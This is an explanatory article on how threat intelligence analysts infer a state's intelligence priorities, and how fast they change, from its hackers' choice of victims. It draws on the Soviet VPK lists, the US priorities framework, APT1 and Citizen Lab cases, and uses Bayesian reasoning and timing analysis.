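# Inferring a state's intelligence priorities, and how fast they change, from its hacking

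## How do governments decide what their hackers should collect?

Cyber espionage is the secret copying of information from other people's computers on behalf of a government. Intelligence services do much of it themselves and hire companies or recruit criminals for the rest. Governments rarely publish what they want their spies to learn, but hacking leaves traces on the victims' machines. Threat intelligence analysts, who work for security companies, technology firms and government agencies, gather those traces, sort them by culprit and warn likely victims. Some also use the choice of victims to infer what the hackers were told to collect. If a country's hackers start targeting vaccine laboratories, as several countries' hackers did in 2020, someone in its government probably wants information about vaccines.

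Inferring a state's priorities from its hacking assumes that hackers follow orders and that those orders reflect what leaders care about. How well this assumption holds depends on the institutions between leaders and hackers, which differ a good deal from country to country.

### From a question to a break-in

Suppose a president hears that a neighbouring country may lease a port to a rival's navy, and asks the security council whether it is true. The council's staff keep a ranked list of subjects for the intelligence services, and they move the neighbour's defence policy from the third rank to the first. The policy is now a high *intelligence priority*, a subject that a government ranks as important for its spies to learn about. Because "defence policy" is too broad to collect directly, intelligence officers break it down into *collection requirements*, the specific questions or items that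 a service must obtain, such as the draft lease, its length and price, and the names of the ministers who oppose it.

The next step is *tasking*, the order that assigns a requirement to a particular unit, contractor or hacking group. Spies at the embassy may receive the same requirement. The hackers' commander then picks victims who probably hold the answer. The neighbour's defence ministry is the obvious choice, but the port authority, a minister's private email account and the law firm drafting the lease may all hold the same document and be easier to hack. The last step is the intrusion. An assistant at the law firm opens the attachment to an email about a shipping conference, which gives the hackers access. If the same group spent the previous year inside the networks of the neighbour's energy companies, its move to the port is a *retasking*, meaning that the government has moved an existing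 group to a new requirement.

An outsider sees only the two ends of this chain. The president's question may be public, or easy to guess from speeches and the news. The intrusion and its victims come to light when a security product catches the attachment or the law firm calls in investigators, but only in part, because many victims never notice and others keep quiet. The ranking, the requirement and the tasking stay secret unless a defector, a leak or a court case reveals them. Analysts otherwise have to guess at them, and can easily guess wrong, because a break-in at the law firm would look much the same if the hackers had come for another client's papers.

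Analysts also have to work out whose hackers they are looking at. They start by sorting intrusions into *threat groups*, sets of intrusions that they attribute to one team and label with a name such as APT32 or TA419. Companies draw the boundaries differently, so one team can have several labels. Analysts begin with technical overlap, such as the same unusual malicious program, rented servers, or habits in registering web addresses. To tie the group to a state they need more, such as working hours that fit one time zone, traces of a language in the code, or a mistake that exposes a person or a building. In 2013 the security company Mandiant attributed the group it called APT1 to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, and a year later US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers by name. Governments can add intercepted messages and human sources, which they seldom publish. Analysts also look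 at who gains from the thefts, which can make their reasoning circular. If they attributed a group to China because its victims interested China, they cannot then use the same victims as fresh evidence of what China wants.

### The Soviet lists

The best public view of the hidden steps comes from a time before hacking mattered much. In 1981 a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell by French intelligence, passed it some 4,000 secret documents. Vetrov's job was to evaluate what the KGB's scientific spies brought home, so the documents covered goals and failures as well as successes, according to *The Farewell Dossier*, Weiss's account from his time on the US National Security Council staff. The US Department of Defense released much of the substance in a white paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The paper named no author, but Robert Gates,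 then head of analysis at the CIA, strongly hinted at its origin in a covering note, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985), telling an acquaintance that "you may find the graphics and style familiar".

The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), which coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons, was at the centre of the system. *Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union*, a secret estimate by the US Director of Central Intelligence from November 1984, describes its procedure. Engineers in the defence industry's institutes and design bureaus went through foreign journals, along with some material from covert sources such as intercepted communications, and wrote down what they lacked. A technical centre compiled and ranked the requests. The VPK made the final decision and issued the list to the collectors, which were the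 KGB, the military intelligence service GRU and the East European services, as well as the Academy of Sciences, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and two state committees. The collectors sent what they obtained to the technical centre, which passed it to the ministries. Every institute had to report to the centre each month on how it had used foreign technology.

Each requirement was remarkably specific. According to the Director of Central Intelligence, it generally identified the item, its priority, the ministry that had asked for it, the likeliest sources, the budget and the date on which the requirement would lapse. The estimate's drafters thought that the VPK "probably" revised the lists once a year. The Department of Defense reproduced three entries:

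| Period | Item wanted | Who asked | Spending limit | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Technical documents on three models of the IBM 370 computer, no older than 1974 | Ministry of the Radio Industry | Not given | KGB |
| Late 1970s | Components for a cruise missile's digital memory, coded "most critical" | Three ministries jointly | 170,000 rubles | KGB |
| Early 1980s | A US machine for testing memory chips | Ministry of the Electronics Industry | 4.5 million rubles | Ministry of Foreign Trade and KGB |

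The IBM entry named the company as the place to look, and some other entries named individual people. These requirements determined the victim in advance. An outsider who had caught the KGB looking for those manuals inside IBM could have inferred the requirement almost word for word.

The Department of Defense reported that the VPK issued between 3,000 and 5,000 new, amended and reapproved requirements a year, and that the number grew by about 15 per cent annually. The VPK set aside roughly half a billion rubles a year to meet them, or about $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power.

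Published figures for the success rate look contradictory. The white paper reports that about one-third of requirements were fully or partly met each year. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* reports that 50 per cent, or more than 3,500, were fully met over the 1976–80 five-year plan. Weiss puts the rate for Line X, the KGB's operating arm for scientific espionage, at two-thirds to three-quarters.

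The two lower figures are consistent. The VPK could reapprove requirements that its collectors had missed, so the share met over five years should exceed the share met in any single year. The absolute numbers also agree. Meeting 3,500 requirements in five years averages 700 a year, and the white paper puts the early 1980s rate about 50 per cent higher, at roughly 1,050, which is close to a third of the 3,500 or so requirements then issued annually. Weiss's figure covers a single collector and gives no period. It may be right, since the intelligence services did better than the other collectors and supplied about 90 per cent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials valued most. All of these numbers come from Soviet officials reporting on their own programme, and the National Academies warned that these officials had a motive to inflate its successes.

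If the one-third figure is roughly right, someone who knew only what the Soviets stole would have missed most of what they wanted in any given year. Failed attempts are therefore as useful to an analyst as successful ones, and in hacking they are often easier to see, because a blocked email leaves a record.

Governments also steal only part of the information they want. The Director of Central Intelligence found that the Soviet Union turned to clandestine collection when open publications, scientific exchanges and legal purchases could not meet its requirements, and well over half of what the intelligence services themselves acquired on aerospace was unclassified. A subject can therefore be a high priority for a government and produce few break-ins, because the information is available openly or legally.

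By 1971 Soviet collectors had obtained material on the US space shuttle, but the aviation-engine institute that might have used it showed little interest. Two years later the same institute was translating hundreds of documents on the shuttle. US estimators concluded from this change, and from construction at Soviet plants, that Moscow had decided in 1973–74 to copy the shuttle with some modifications. If they had relied on the early collection alone, they would have dated the decision too early.

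### The American framework

The United States publishes its procedure for setting intelligence priorities but keeps the priorities themselves secret. President George W. Bush created the present system, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF), by a directive of 24 February 2003. An internal newsletter article at the NSA, the electronic spying agency, announced it to staff: *NIPF–What Is It and What Does It MEAN for Intelligence Community Priorities?* (2003). The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls the framework perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing US intelligence. Its rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 204, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies.

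Under the January 2021 text, the president and the national security adviser set the top tier of priorities, cabinet departments and agency heads contribute their needs, and only the Director of National Intelligence may change the list. Each collection requirement carries the code of the priority it serves, so officials can trace one to the other.

The schedule for reviewing the list has varied. The 2007 rules provided for the National Security Council's senior members to review topics twice a year (ODNI, 2007). The 2015 version of the directive required annual publication and a quarterly review (ODNI, 2015). The 2021 version mentions "routine" reviews but sets no interval. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on The President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022) required senior officials to update the president's own list at least every two years.

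Urgent changes follow a shorter process. The Director of National Intelligence can change priorities ad hoc when a new issue emerges. Under the 2022 memorandum, after consulting the national security adviser, the director could also respond to a crisis by raising any item in the framework to Priority 1 for up to 180 days at a time.

A Soviet requirement started with an engineer who lacked a part, and was then sent up for approval. American priorities start with policymakers, and people below them turn those priorities into requirements. The VPK's entries named a machine and a price, while the American framework ranks subjects. An analyst could therefore match a single theft to an entry on the Soviet list, but would need several thefts, and a judgement about what they have in common, to infer an American-style priority.

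### China's bureaus and contractors

China has published neither its intelligence priorities nor how it sets them, and outsiders know its system mainly from criminal charges and leaked contractor files. The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, has provincial and city bureaus as well as a headquarters, and the bureaus often work through companies. In 2018 US prosecutors charged two men, alleging that they worked for a technology company in Tianjin and hacked in association with the ministry's bureau there. In 2021 they charged three officers of the ministry's Hainan branch and a hacker at a company that the officers had allegedly set up as a front. The army has its own hacking units, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, pays for hacks of dissidents and critics abroad.

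Contractors sometimes hack victims without an order from the government. When US prosecutors charged employees of the Chinese company i-Soon in 2025, they alleged that it had hacked some victims at the request of China's Ministry of State Security and Ministry of Public Security and others on its own initiative, and had then tried to sell the stolen data to dozens of the ministries' bureaus. An intrusion that a contractor carries out on its own initiative shows what it thought officials would buy. This is still evidence of demand, because contractors who guess badly don't get paid, but it is weaker evidence than an order. Investigators can't tell from the victim's logs which kind of intrusion took place.

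### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Three Russian services hack abroad. The GRU, which once collected for the VPK, spies and sabotages. The SVR, the successor to the KGB's foreign arm, specialises in long, quiet espionage against governments and the firms that supply them. The FSB, the domestic security service, watches Russia's neighbours and opponents of the government, though some of its units have a much wider range of targets. The services' duties overlap. In 2016 investigators found one group linked to the GRU and another linked to Russian civilian intelligence inside the network of the US Democratic National Committee, but no sign that they were working together. When two groups hack the same victim, the state may have given both services the same requirement, as in the Soviet lists, or the services may be competing for the same customer.

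In Iran, state hacking is run mainly by the Revolutionary Guards and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security, and both use private companies. Groups linked to the Guards often pursue dissidents, journalists and policy experts, while the ministry's groups have focused on governments and telecommunications companies in the Middle East. Most known North Korean groups belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence service. Some of them collect military technology or diplomatic papers, and others steal money, especially cryptocurrency. A North Korean break-in at a company may therefore be meant to raise money, in which case it is not evidence of what the leadership wants to learn.

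### Standing and urgent requirements

Some requirements last for years. According to the Department of Defense, electronics and communications equipment accounted for about half of the VPK requirements fulfilled both in 1976–80 and in the first years of the next plan. Such requirements lead to steady thefts from the same kinds of victim. Analysts can learn from these thefts what a government wants, but they can hardly tell when that interest began.

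Urgent requirements can be dated because events create them. In 2025, while President Trump was saying that he wanted to acquire Greenland, officials under the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, sent the heads of US agencies a "collection emphasis message" that told them to pay more attention to the island. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Straight Arrow News' *US reportedly intensifying intelligence-gathering efforts on Greenland* and Gizmodo's *U.S. Amps Up Spying on Greenland and Denmark* relayed it. The agencies already had satellites, interception equipment and trained staff, and the message changed what they were to use these on.

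An urgent requirement can also become a standing one. In the early 1970s the United States had no collection requirements on Soviet theft of technology, and Weiss remembers officials answering warnings with "no requirements and no interest". Vetrov's documents moved the subject to the top of the list "overnight", in Weiss's word. The CIA set up a centre to work on it, and in January 1983 President Reagan signed a directive that made controlling technology part of US strategy towards the Soviet Union.

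## What can the choice of victims reveal about a state's priorities?

To infer a collection requirement, an analyst has to work back from the break-ins to the office that wanted them. *Victimology* is the study of an attacker's choice of victims to learn what the attacker wanted. It works best when the victims have little in common except one thing that a government would want. In the invented port case, for example, the lease connects the port authority, law firm and minister, which otherwise seem an odd set of victims.

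### The missing side of the diamond

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) sets out a scheme for recording intrusions that analysts still use. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework*, for example, builds on it. Every event in the scheme has four corners: the adversary, the capability (a malicious program or a technique), the infrastructure (the servers, web addresses and email accounts that deliver it) and the victim. Analysts follow the links between corners to find out more. They can trace a malicious program on one victim's machine to the server it contacts, then use the server's other connections to find more victims.

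The basic diamond connects every pair of corners except adversary and victim. An investigator at the victim's office can find the hackers' tools and servers, but no log records why they came. Caltagirone and colleagues therefore added a "social-political" link between the two, which an analyst has to work out to infer a state's priorities. They compare it to the link between a producer and a consumer, because the victim unwittingly supplies something the attacker needs, such as trade secrets or computing power.

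They also separate the operator, who does the hacking, from the customer, who benefits. Almost all the evidence about the customer's priorities comes from the operator. On the victim's side, they separate people and organisations from their machines and accounts. Hackers may take over a university's server just to send emails to a ministry, so the break-in isn't evidence that they're interested in the university's research. But if hackers lose access to a victim and spend time and money getting back in, they probably want something that victim has.

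The diamond can mislead analysts when several groups share an intrusion. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a network equipment company, warns that one group may now break in and another take over. An analyst who draws a single diamond for both groups may then conclude that the second group's customer chose a victim that the first group picked.

### What analysts look at

| Feature | What it can show | How it can mislead |
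|---|---|---|
| Sector | The broad subject of interest | Many governments spy on the same sectors |
| Organisation | A narrower subject, especially if few organisations hold the answer | The organisation may only be a way in to a client or supplier |
| Victim's job | Which of the organisation's secrets the hackers want | Hackers also attack assistants and network administrators for their access |
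| Data taken | Something close to the requirement itself | Traces often vanish, and hackers copy files in bulk |
| Number of people approached, and effort spent on each | Whether the hackers wanted a particular person | Other recipients may never have reported their emails |
| Whether the victim is new for the group | A possible retasking | The victim may be new only to the analysts |

The stolen data are the best evidence of a state's priorities and the hardest to get. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), which named Unit 61398, describes how APT1's hackers packed files into compressed archives, sent them out and deleted the archives. Ordinary use of the computers had usually overwritten the traces by the time investigators arrived.

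In one case Mandiant described, the group spent two and a half years from 2008 inside a company in a wholesale industry, repeatedly reading the email of the chief executive, the top lawyer and other executives. During the same period, news organisations reported that China had negotiated a double-digit cut in the unit price of one of the company's main commodities. Mandiant conceded that this might be a coincidence. Still, the choice of mailboxes suggests an interest in the company's bargaining position, which nobody could have inferred from its sector alone.

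The effort hackers put into targeting one person can show how much that person matters to the state. *Tall Tales* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes at least 13 deceptive emails that hackers sent within a month to Carmen Lau, a Hong Kong activist exiled in Britain. The researchers concluded that Lau was a high-priority target. The bounty that Hong Kong's police had put on Lau also supports this conclusion.

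A cheap intrusion is weaker evidence of a state's priorities, because a government doesn't have to want the contents very much to pay for it. Brown and colleagues cite leaked files from the contractor i-Soon that price data from Vietnam's economy ministry at about $55,000 and access to a Vietnamese traffic police website at $15,000.

A new kind of victim may point to a new intelligence requirement. Only two of APT1's 141 known victims appeared to work in a language other than English, and Mandiant interpreted the attacks on them as tasks outside the group's normal work. The number of new victims Mandiant found also rose each year, but it warned that its own growth might explain the increase. Analysts need a reasonably full record of a group's usual targets to tell whether a victim is new and when a change occurred.

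### The lure and the target

A *lure* is the subject or pretext of a deceptive email. It is easy to mistake for what the hackers want to know, because it is often the first thing a victim or journalist sees.

Brown and colleagues collected some elaborate attempts to break into people's email accounts. A Uyghur-Canadian activist received an invitation to preview a documentary film. A Taiwanese media organisation received an interview request from someone posing as a member of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Scilla Alecci, who had coordinated the consortium's investigation into China's harassment of critics abroad, heard from "Bin Bai", supposedly a Beijing court assistant falsely accused of stealing up to 300 million yuan. The hackers chose these topics as pretexts and had no need to learn about documentaries or embezzlement.

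A lure contains some information, mostly about the recipient. Mandiant published a sample of the names of files that APT1 attached to its emails, including a China–US aviation symposium, an outlook for oil-field services and an adjustment to employee benefits. The first two hint at where the recipients worked, but the third would suit any office. Once an analyst knows who the recipients were, the file names add little.

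Analysts are most likely to mistake the subject of a phishing email for the state's intelligence priority during a crisis, when many people open emails about it. A group that has spied on foreign ministries for years will send diplomats an email about an earthquake the week it happens, and go on stealing diplomatic papers. If the group sends the same email to seismologists, it has chosen a new kind of victim, and that change would deserve attention whatever the email was about.

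### How far should the evidence move an estimate?

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this difference. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

In the invented port case, the hacking group has spent a year inside the neighbour's energy companies. A foreign analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the group has a new requirement about the port. Then the port authority and its law firm turn up among the group's victims. The analyst judges that, if the group had the new requirement, the probability of such victims coming to light would be 0.6. It is not higher because the hackers might fail or go unnoticed. Under routine work the probability would be 0.15, because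 the group occasionally hacks a port or a law firm anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.15 = 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 4, a probability of 50 per cent.

Now suppose the analyst sees only a lure, an email about the port dispute that the group has sent to the energy companies it always attacks. Such an email would be very likely under the new requirement, say 0.9, but also fairly likely under routine work, say 0.6, because the dispute is in all the newspapers. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 4 and the estimate rises only to about 27 per cent. The lure is much weaker evidence than the victims were, even though it is more likely under the new requirement (0.9, against 0.6 for the victims).

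The most debatable number is usually the probability of seeing these victims if the group is doing routine work. If the group hacks ports and law firms more often than the analyst thought, and this probability is 0.3 rather than 0.15, the victims raise the estimate to only 33 per cent. If it is 0.05, they raise the estimate to 75 per cent. An analyst can get this probability only from the group's past record.

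The analyst also cannot multiply the two ratios after seeing both a new set of victims and a topical lure. Any hacker writing to a port authority might well write about the port, so once the analyst has counted the victims, the lure's ratio falls to nearly 1 and the estimate stays close to 50 per cent. Multiplying the ratios would wrongly give a ratio of 6 and an estimate of 60 per cent.

### China's Five-Year Plan as a target list

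Mandiant's report on APT1 contains the best-known attempt to match victims to a government's published goals. Mandiant had found the group in 141 organisations since 2006, 115 of them in the United States. It sorted the victims into 20 industries using a business directory and, where possible, the stolen data. It reported that APT1 had targeted at least four of the seven "strategic emerging industries" in China's 12th Five-Year Plan (2011 to 2015), but did not name the four.

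The seven industries cover much of a modern economy. *Backgrounder* (Casey and Koleski, 2011), Mandiant's source for the plan, lists them as clean energy technology, next-generation information technology, biotechnology, high-end equipment manufacturing, alternative energy, new materials and clean energy vehicles, with 37 projects under them. The Chinese government issued a more detailed plan for these industries in July 2012. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Unofficial Summary of 12th FYP on Strategic Emerging Industries* (2013) describes 20 projects in that plan, including recycling, television panels, vaccines, crop breeding, airliners, satellites, trains and high-quality steel. About 12 of Mandiant's 20 industries have an obvious counterpart among these projects. Most of the rest are services and public bodies, such as law, finance, education and government.

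Hitting four of the plan's seven industries is weak evidence that APT1 was following the plan. If each industry made up 1 per cent of the organisations that APT1 might have hacked, and the group chose its 141 victims without regard to the plan, it would have had about a 76 per cent chance of hitting any one of the industries and roughly a 94 per cent chance of hitting at least four. Even if a group following the plan were certain to hit at least four, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.07. An analyst who had put the probability that APT1 was following the plan at 20 per cent should therefore raise it to at most about 21 per cent.

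The dates don't support the match either. China released the plan in March 2011, five years after APT1's first known intrusion. In January 2011 alone, the group broke into at least 17 new victims in 10 industries. China's interest in the plan's industries may be older than the plan, since Casey and Koleski found that four of the seven were already targets in the previous one. But a list that would fit thefts from 2006 to 2015 can't reveal any particular requirement.

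Other countries' spies would have chosen targets that matched the plan too. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), which then coordinated US defences against foreign spies, expected foreign collectors in general to be most interested in information technology, scarce natural resources, military and aerospace technology, and fast-growing civilian fields such as clean energy and health care. Most of this overlaps with the Chinese list. Hackers who attack China also choose familiar sectors. In a Chinese security company's annual count, reported in Global Times' *Over 1,300 overseas APT attacks target China's 14 key sectors in 2024* (2025), the five most affected sectors were government, education, research, defence and transport.

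Analysts have still kept matching victims to plans. CrowdStrike (2015), another security company, matched Chinese hacking groups to the sectors in the 13th plan and counted 28 groups active in one sector alone. China's legislature adopted the 15th plan on 12 March 2026, according to China Briefing, a business publication. According to CGTN's (2026) summary, that month's government work report promotes sectors including chips, aerospace, biomedicine, quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and 6G. PolySwarm, a security firm, has forecast from the new plan that Chinese hackers will concentrate on the countries that lead in the plan's chosen sectors, including the United States, Taiwan, Japan and Germany, though it is hard to see how this forecast could prove wrong.

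A plan can still be useful evidence if its match with the victims is narrow. If a group had hacked three of the world's few makers of a component soon after a plan first called for a domestic version, the match would probably not be chance. For a group with victims as varied as APT1's, it would be more useful to compare the share of its victims in the plan's industries with the same share for unrelated groups. Mandiant did not publish that comparison. Elsewhere in its report, it concluded that APT1 "does not target industries systematically" and probably steals from an enormous range of them all the time.

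The weakness of the match barely weakens Mandiant's attribution of the group to China, for which it had much better evidence. For instance, Mandiant watched the hackers log in to their own servers in 1,905 sessions, and in 97 per cent of them the hackers used a Chinese keyboard setting. But because the match is weak, it adds almost nothing to our knowledge of what the group was after.

### Testing rival explanations

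Mandiant concluded that either APT1 was Unit 61398, or another secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work at the unit's gates. The security writer Jeffrey Carr objected in *Mandiant APT1 Report Has Critical Analytic Flaws* that Mandiant had not tested enough alternatives. After a call with Mandiant's executives, he softened some of his criticism in *More on Mandiant's APT1 Report* (Carr, 2013), but he kept pressing the point about alternatives. *Who Are The Players in China's Targeting of Foreign Technology IP?* (Carr, 2013) listed other Chinese bodies he thought Mandiant should have ruled out, including the Ministry of State Security, other military departments, research institutes, defence companies and organised hacker groups.

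Mandiant's shorter list may have been good enough for attribution, and the later US charges against the unit's officers support it. Carr's list matters more for inferring priorities, because a defence company and an army unit would steal for different reasons. The Internet Governance Project (2013), an academic policy group, accepted that some part of the Chinese government had ordered or approved the hacking, but thought that 20 to 30 people could have run it. It saw a modest spying operation rather than the huge one Mandiant described, and no coordinated plan to target strategic technology. Thinkst (2013), a security research firm, worried that rival theories could all meet Mandiant's standard of proof.

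Carr recommended *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a method that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Heuer had noticed that analysts tend to pick the most likely answer by intuition, look for evidence that fits it and stop when they find some. His remedy is to list all the plausible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who disagree, and then check each piece of evidence against every hypothesis. The analyst drops evidence that fits them all equally well, because it has no diagnostic value (in Bayesian terms, its likelihood ratio is 1). The analyst then tries to disprove the remaining hypotheses and checks how far the result depends on a few items that might be wrong. The final report includes the less likely hypotheses as well as the most likely one, and says which future events would change the conclusion.

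Applied to what APT1 was after, a small version might look like this:

| Evidence from Mandiant's report | The group works through the plan's industries | The group has a broad standing requirement for foreign business and technology | The group takes what is easy and finds a buyer later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims in at least four of the seven strategic industries | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Law firms, media companies and international organisations among the victims | Weakly against | Fits | Fits |
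| At least 17 new victims in 10 industries in a month | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Access to victims for 356 days on average, with repeated visits | Fits | Fits | Weakly against |

Heuer's method discards the first row, which would have been enough for anyone trying to confirm that China's hacking followed the plan. The hypothesis of a broad standing requirement survives best, but it has an unfair advantage because it allows for almost any victim, which makes it very hard to contradict. It also predicts very little about whom the group will attack next.

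Brown and colleagues used a similar approach on a smaller question, the origin of the "Bin Bai" who wrote to Alecci. They considered three explanations: the hackers had invented the man and his story, they had borrowed a real story from the Chinese news site Caixin and a genuine account on X, or the story was real and the hackers ran the account. Caixin was unlikely to have knowingly published a fabrication for the hackers, and a person who claimed to have helped the real Bin Bai flee to Japan said the account wasn't Bin Bai's. Brown and colleagues judged the third explanation probable, and took the effort put into the account as a sign that Alecci was a high-priority target.

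### A contractor's assignments, read from its victims

The same report describes a group that the Citizen Lab calls GLITTER CARP and followed from April 2025. The group used more than a hundred web addresses against Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists and the journalists who write about them. The security company Proofpoint had already seen the same infrastructure in attacks on Taiwan's semiconductor industry in November 2024 and March 2025. Brown and colleagues were highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese government, and concluded with medium confidence that it was a private contractor carrying out several unrelated contracts.

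They thought government units generally work on smaller sets of targets that align directly with the Five-Year Plan, so a group that pursues both exiled activists and chip companies looks more like a business with several customers. They also thought the group probably only broke into email accounts, which could be one specialised job within a larger market. SEQUIN CARP, a second group in the report, kept trying the same trick on Alecci after it had failed, which suggested a smaller budget than a state agency would have.

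Varied victims may be more common among contractors, but they don't rule out a government office. APT1's victims came from 20 industries, and if Mandiant and the US prosecutors were right, APT1 was an army unit. Different teams may also have attacked the two kinds of victim. Brown and colleagues found no overlap between the victims they identified and those Proofpoint identified, and judged the two sets of attacks to be related but perhaps not identical.

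Both the activists and the chip industry were also emailed a malicious program called HealthKick by a fake researcher with nearly the same name, Amelia Chavez. Brown and colleagues attribute these emails to a separate group. Two groups that both target such different victims may be taking work from the same source, but Brown and colleagues could not tell whether the coordination was formal, informal or the result of a common customer, so medium confidence in a shared source seems about right.

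If the group is a contractor with several customers, an analyst should not expect one requirement to explain the whole list of victims. The activists could interest a police bureau, and the chip companies a different office. Someone who assumed a single customer might invent a connection between Uyghur exiles and semiconductors, or conclude that the group had been retasked when its owner had only signed another contract. The analyst should first split the victims by likely customer, then estimate a likelihood ratio for each set.

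## How is the speed of a change in targeting measured?

Analysts measure how quickly a threat group turns to a new kind of victim by the *retasking lag*, the time between the event that creates an intelligence requirement and the first hacking that serves it. A short lag suggests that the government cares about the subject and had hackers free to work on it. Likely victims can also use the lag to estimate how much warning they will have next time.

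### The dates

The invented port case might leave a record like this:

| Date | Port case | How an analyst learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | 1 March: newspapers report the planned lease | From the news, though officials may have known earlier |
| Order to the hackers | Unknown | Almost never |
| Preparation | 20 March: the hackers register a web address resembling the port authority's | From public registration records |
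| First known attempt | 10 April: a deceptive email reaches the law firm | From the firm's email logs |
| Detection | 5 June: security software catches the hackers' program | From the firm or its investigators |
| Publication | 15 September: a security company describes the case | From the company's report |

The lag here is at most 40 days, counted from the news to the email. It is shorter if the hackers made an earlier attempt that nobody noticed. If the port authority finds a similar email from 25 March in its archive, the upper limit falls to 24 days.

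The limit holds only if the email served the new requirement. If the hackers were after another client's papers, their work on the lease may have started later or not at all. This uncertainty is a serious problem with groups that already attack the sector occasionally. A group that averages two known attempts a month on ports has about an 86 per cent chance of making at least one in the month after any event, even an unrelated one. An analyst who treats the first attempt after the news as the start of a retasking will therefore nearly always find a short lag.

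The preparation date helps to narrow down when the order was given. The hackers registered an address that imitates the port authority's, so they had probably received the order by 20 March. An all-purpose address would be much weaker evidence of the timing, because groups often register such addresses in bulk and use them months later.

The starting date is also debatable. If an ambassador told the president about the lease in January, the real lag could be much longer than 40 days. The first known attempts connected with the pandemic came in January 2020, so early that their lag depends heavily on which event it is measured from. Elections are scheduled years ahead, so a lag measured from polling day may be negative.

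Incident databases add their own dating errors. Fesenko, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models*, found that a University of Maryland database sometimes gave the date of a news article instead of the date of the incident. They corrected 29.8 per cent of its dates, by a median of 25 days, which is a large error if the lag itself is only a few weeks. Even after the correction, a hand check of 48 records suggested that about one date in twelve was still wrong. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, noticed large spikes on 1 January in most years of their data, which they assumed were default entries for incidents where only the year was known. An analyst who missed this could mistake the spikes for changes in targeting.

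### How long intruders go unnoticed

According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), intruders in the cases the company investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. The overall figure is lower partly because ransomware attackers reveal themselves to demand payment, and in 44 per cent of ransomware cases the victim learned of the break-in from them. Both medians leave out intruders nobody has detected yet, so the typical spy may stay hidden for longer than 122 days.

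Late detection can also make it impossible to tell when an intrusion began. Hackers who used BRICKSTORM, a malicious program hidden on network equipment, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days. A victim who finds the hackers on day 393 then has no logs from the first 303 days, so an analyst who took the oldest surviving entry as the first attempt would overestimate the lag by about ten months.

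Published reports seldom give enough dates to measure how fast targeting changes. Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, reviewed 1,509 reports from 2014 to 2023 on hacking campaigns, typically by states. They could work out how long a campaign lasted in only 235 cases. Half of these lasted 137 days or less, and the longest lasted nearly five years. Because start dates were often missing, they counted each campaign in the year it ended or, if that was unknown, the year the report appeared. This is reasonable for a ten-year survey, but it makes a change of targets look later than it was.

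### What makes a group quick or slow

The quickest retasking needs no new break-in. A group that has been inside a law firm for a year can search its files for a port lease on the day the order arrives. The only trace might be a change in which files the hackers copy, so an analyst who counts new victims would miss the retasking. Hackers can also take over access that another group has already gained. Mandiant found that among criminals, the median time from one group's break-in to another group's takeover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

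Groups that have to break in can save time by using tools and knowledge they already have. The best measurements of how long operations take are for Russian sabotage in Ukraine. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* times several operations from the start of development to their conclusion. The attack on the election commission's computers in 2014 took three months, and the attacks on the power grid in 2015 and 2016 took 19 and 31 months. Maschmeyer argues that hackers who hurry usually have to accept weaker effects or less control over them.

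Later cases help explain why preparation times differ. *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Maschmeyer, 2024) describes another attack on the grid in 2022 that needed only two months of preparation, because the hackers had learned from the earlier attacks how the equipment worked. Disrupting the internet provider UKRTelecom took a month, using an employee's login details. Reusable disk-wiping programs took a few weeks at most, while the operation that disabled Viasat's satellite modems as the 2022 invasion began probably took more than a year. Spying generally needs less preparation than sabotage, so these times don't apply to espionage, but the reasons they differ probably do.

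An unpatched flaw can also save attackers time when they change targets, because a group that knows of one in common network equipment can use it against any victim that owns the equipment. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers first used a flaw, on average, about seven days before its patch was released.

Language skills matter most when hackers first try to break in. A group that has always written to officials in Vietnamese needs someone who can write a convincing email in Polish. AI language models have made this easier, and Mandiant reports that hackers use them to personalise deceptive messages, so groups may need less time to switch targets now than they did in 2020. Technical knowledge matters more once the hackers are inside. For example, a hacker who knows nothing about vaccines will struggle to pick out the useful file from a vaccine researcher's 50,000. A group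 whose old victims resemble the new ones, such as one that moves from hospitals to vaccine laboratories, can reuse much of its existing skill and knowledge.

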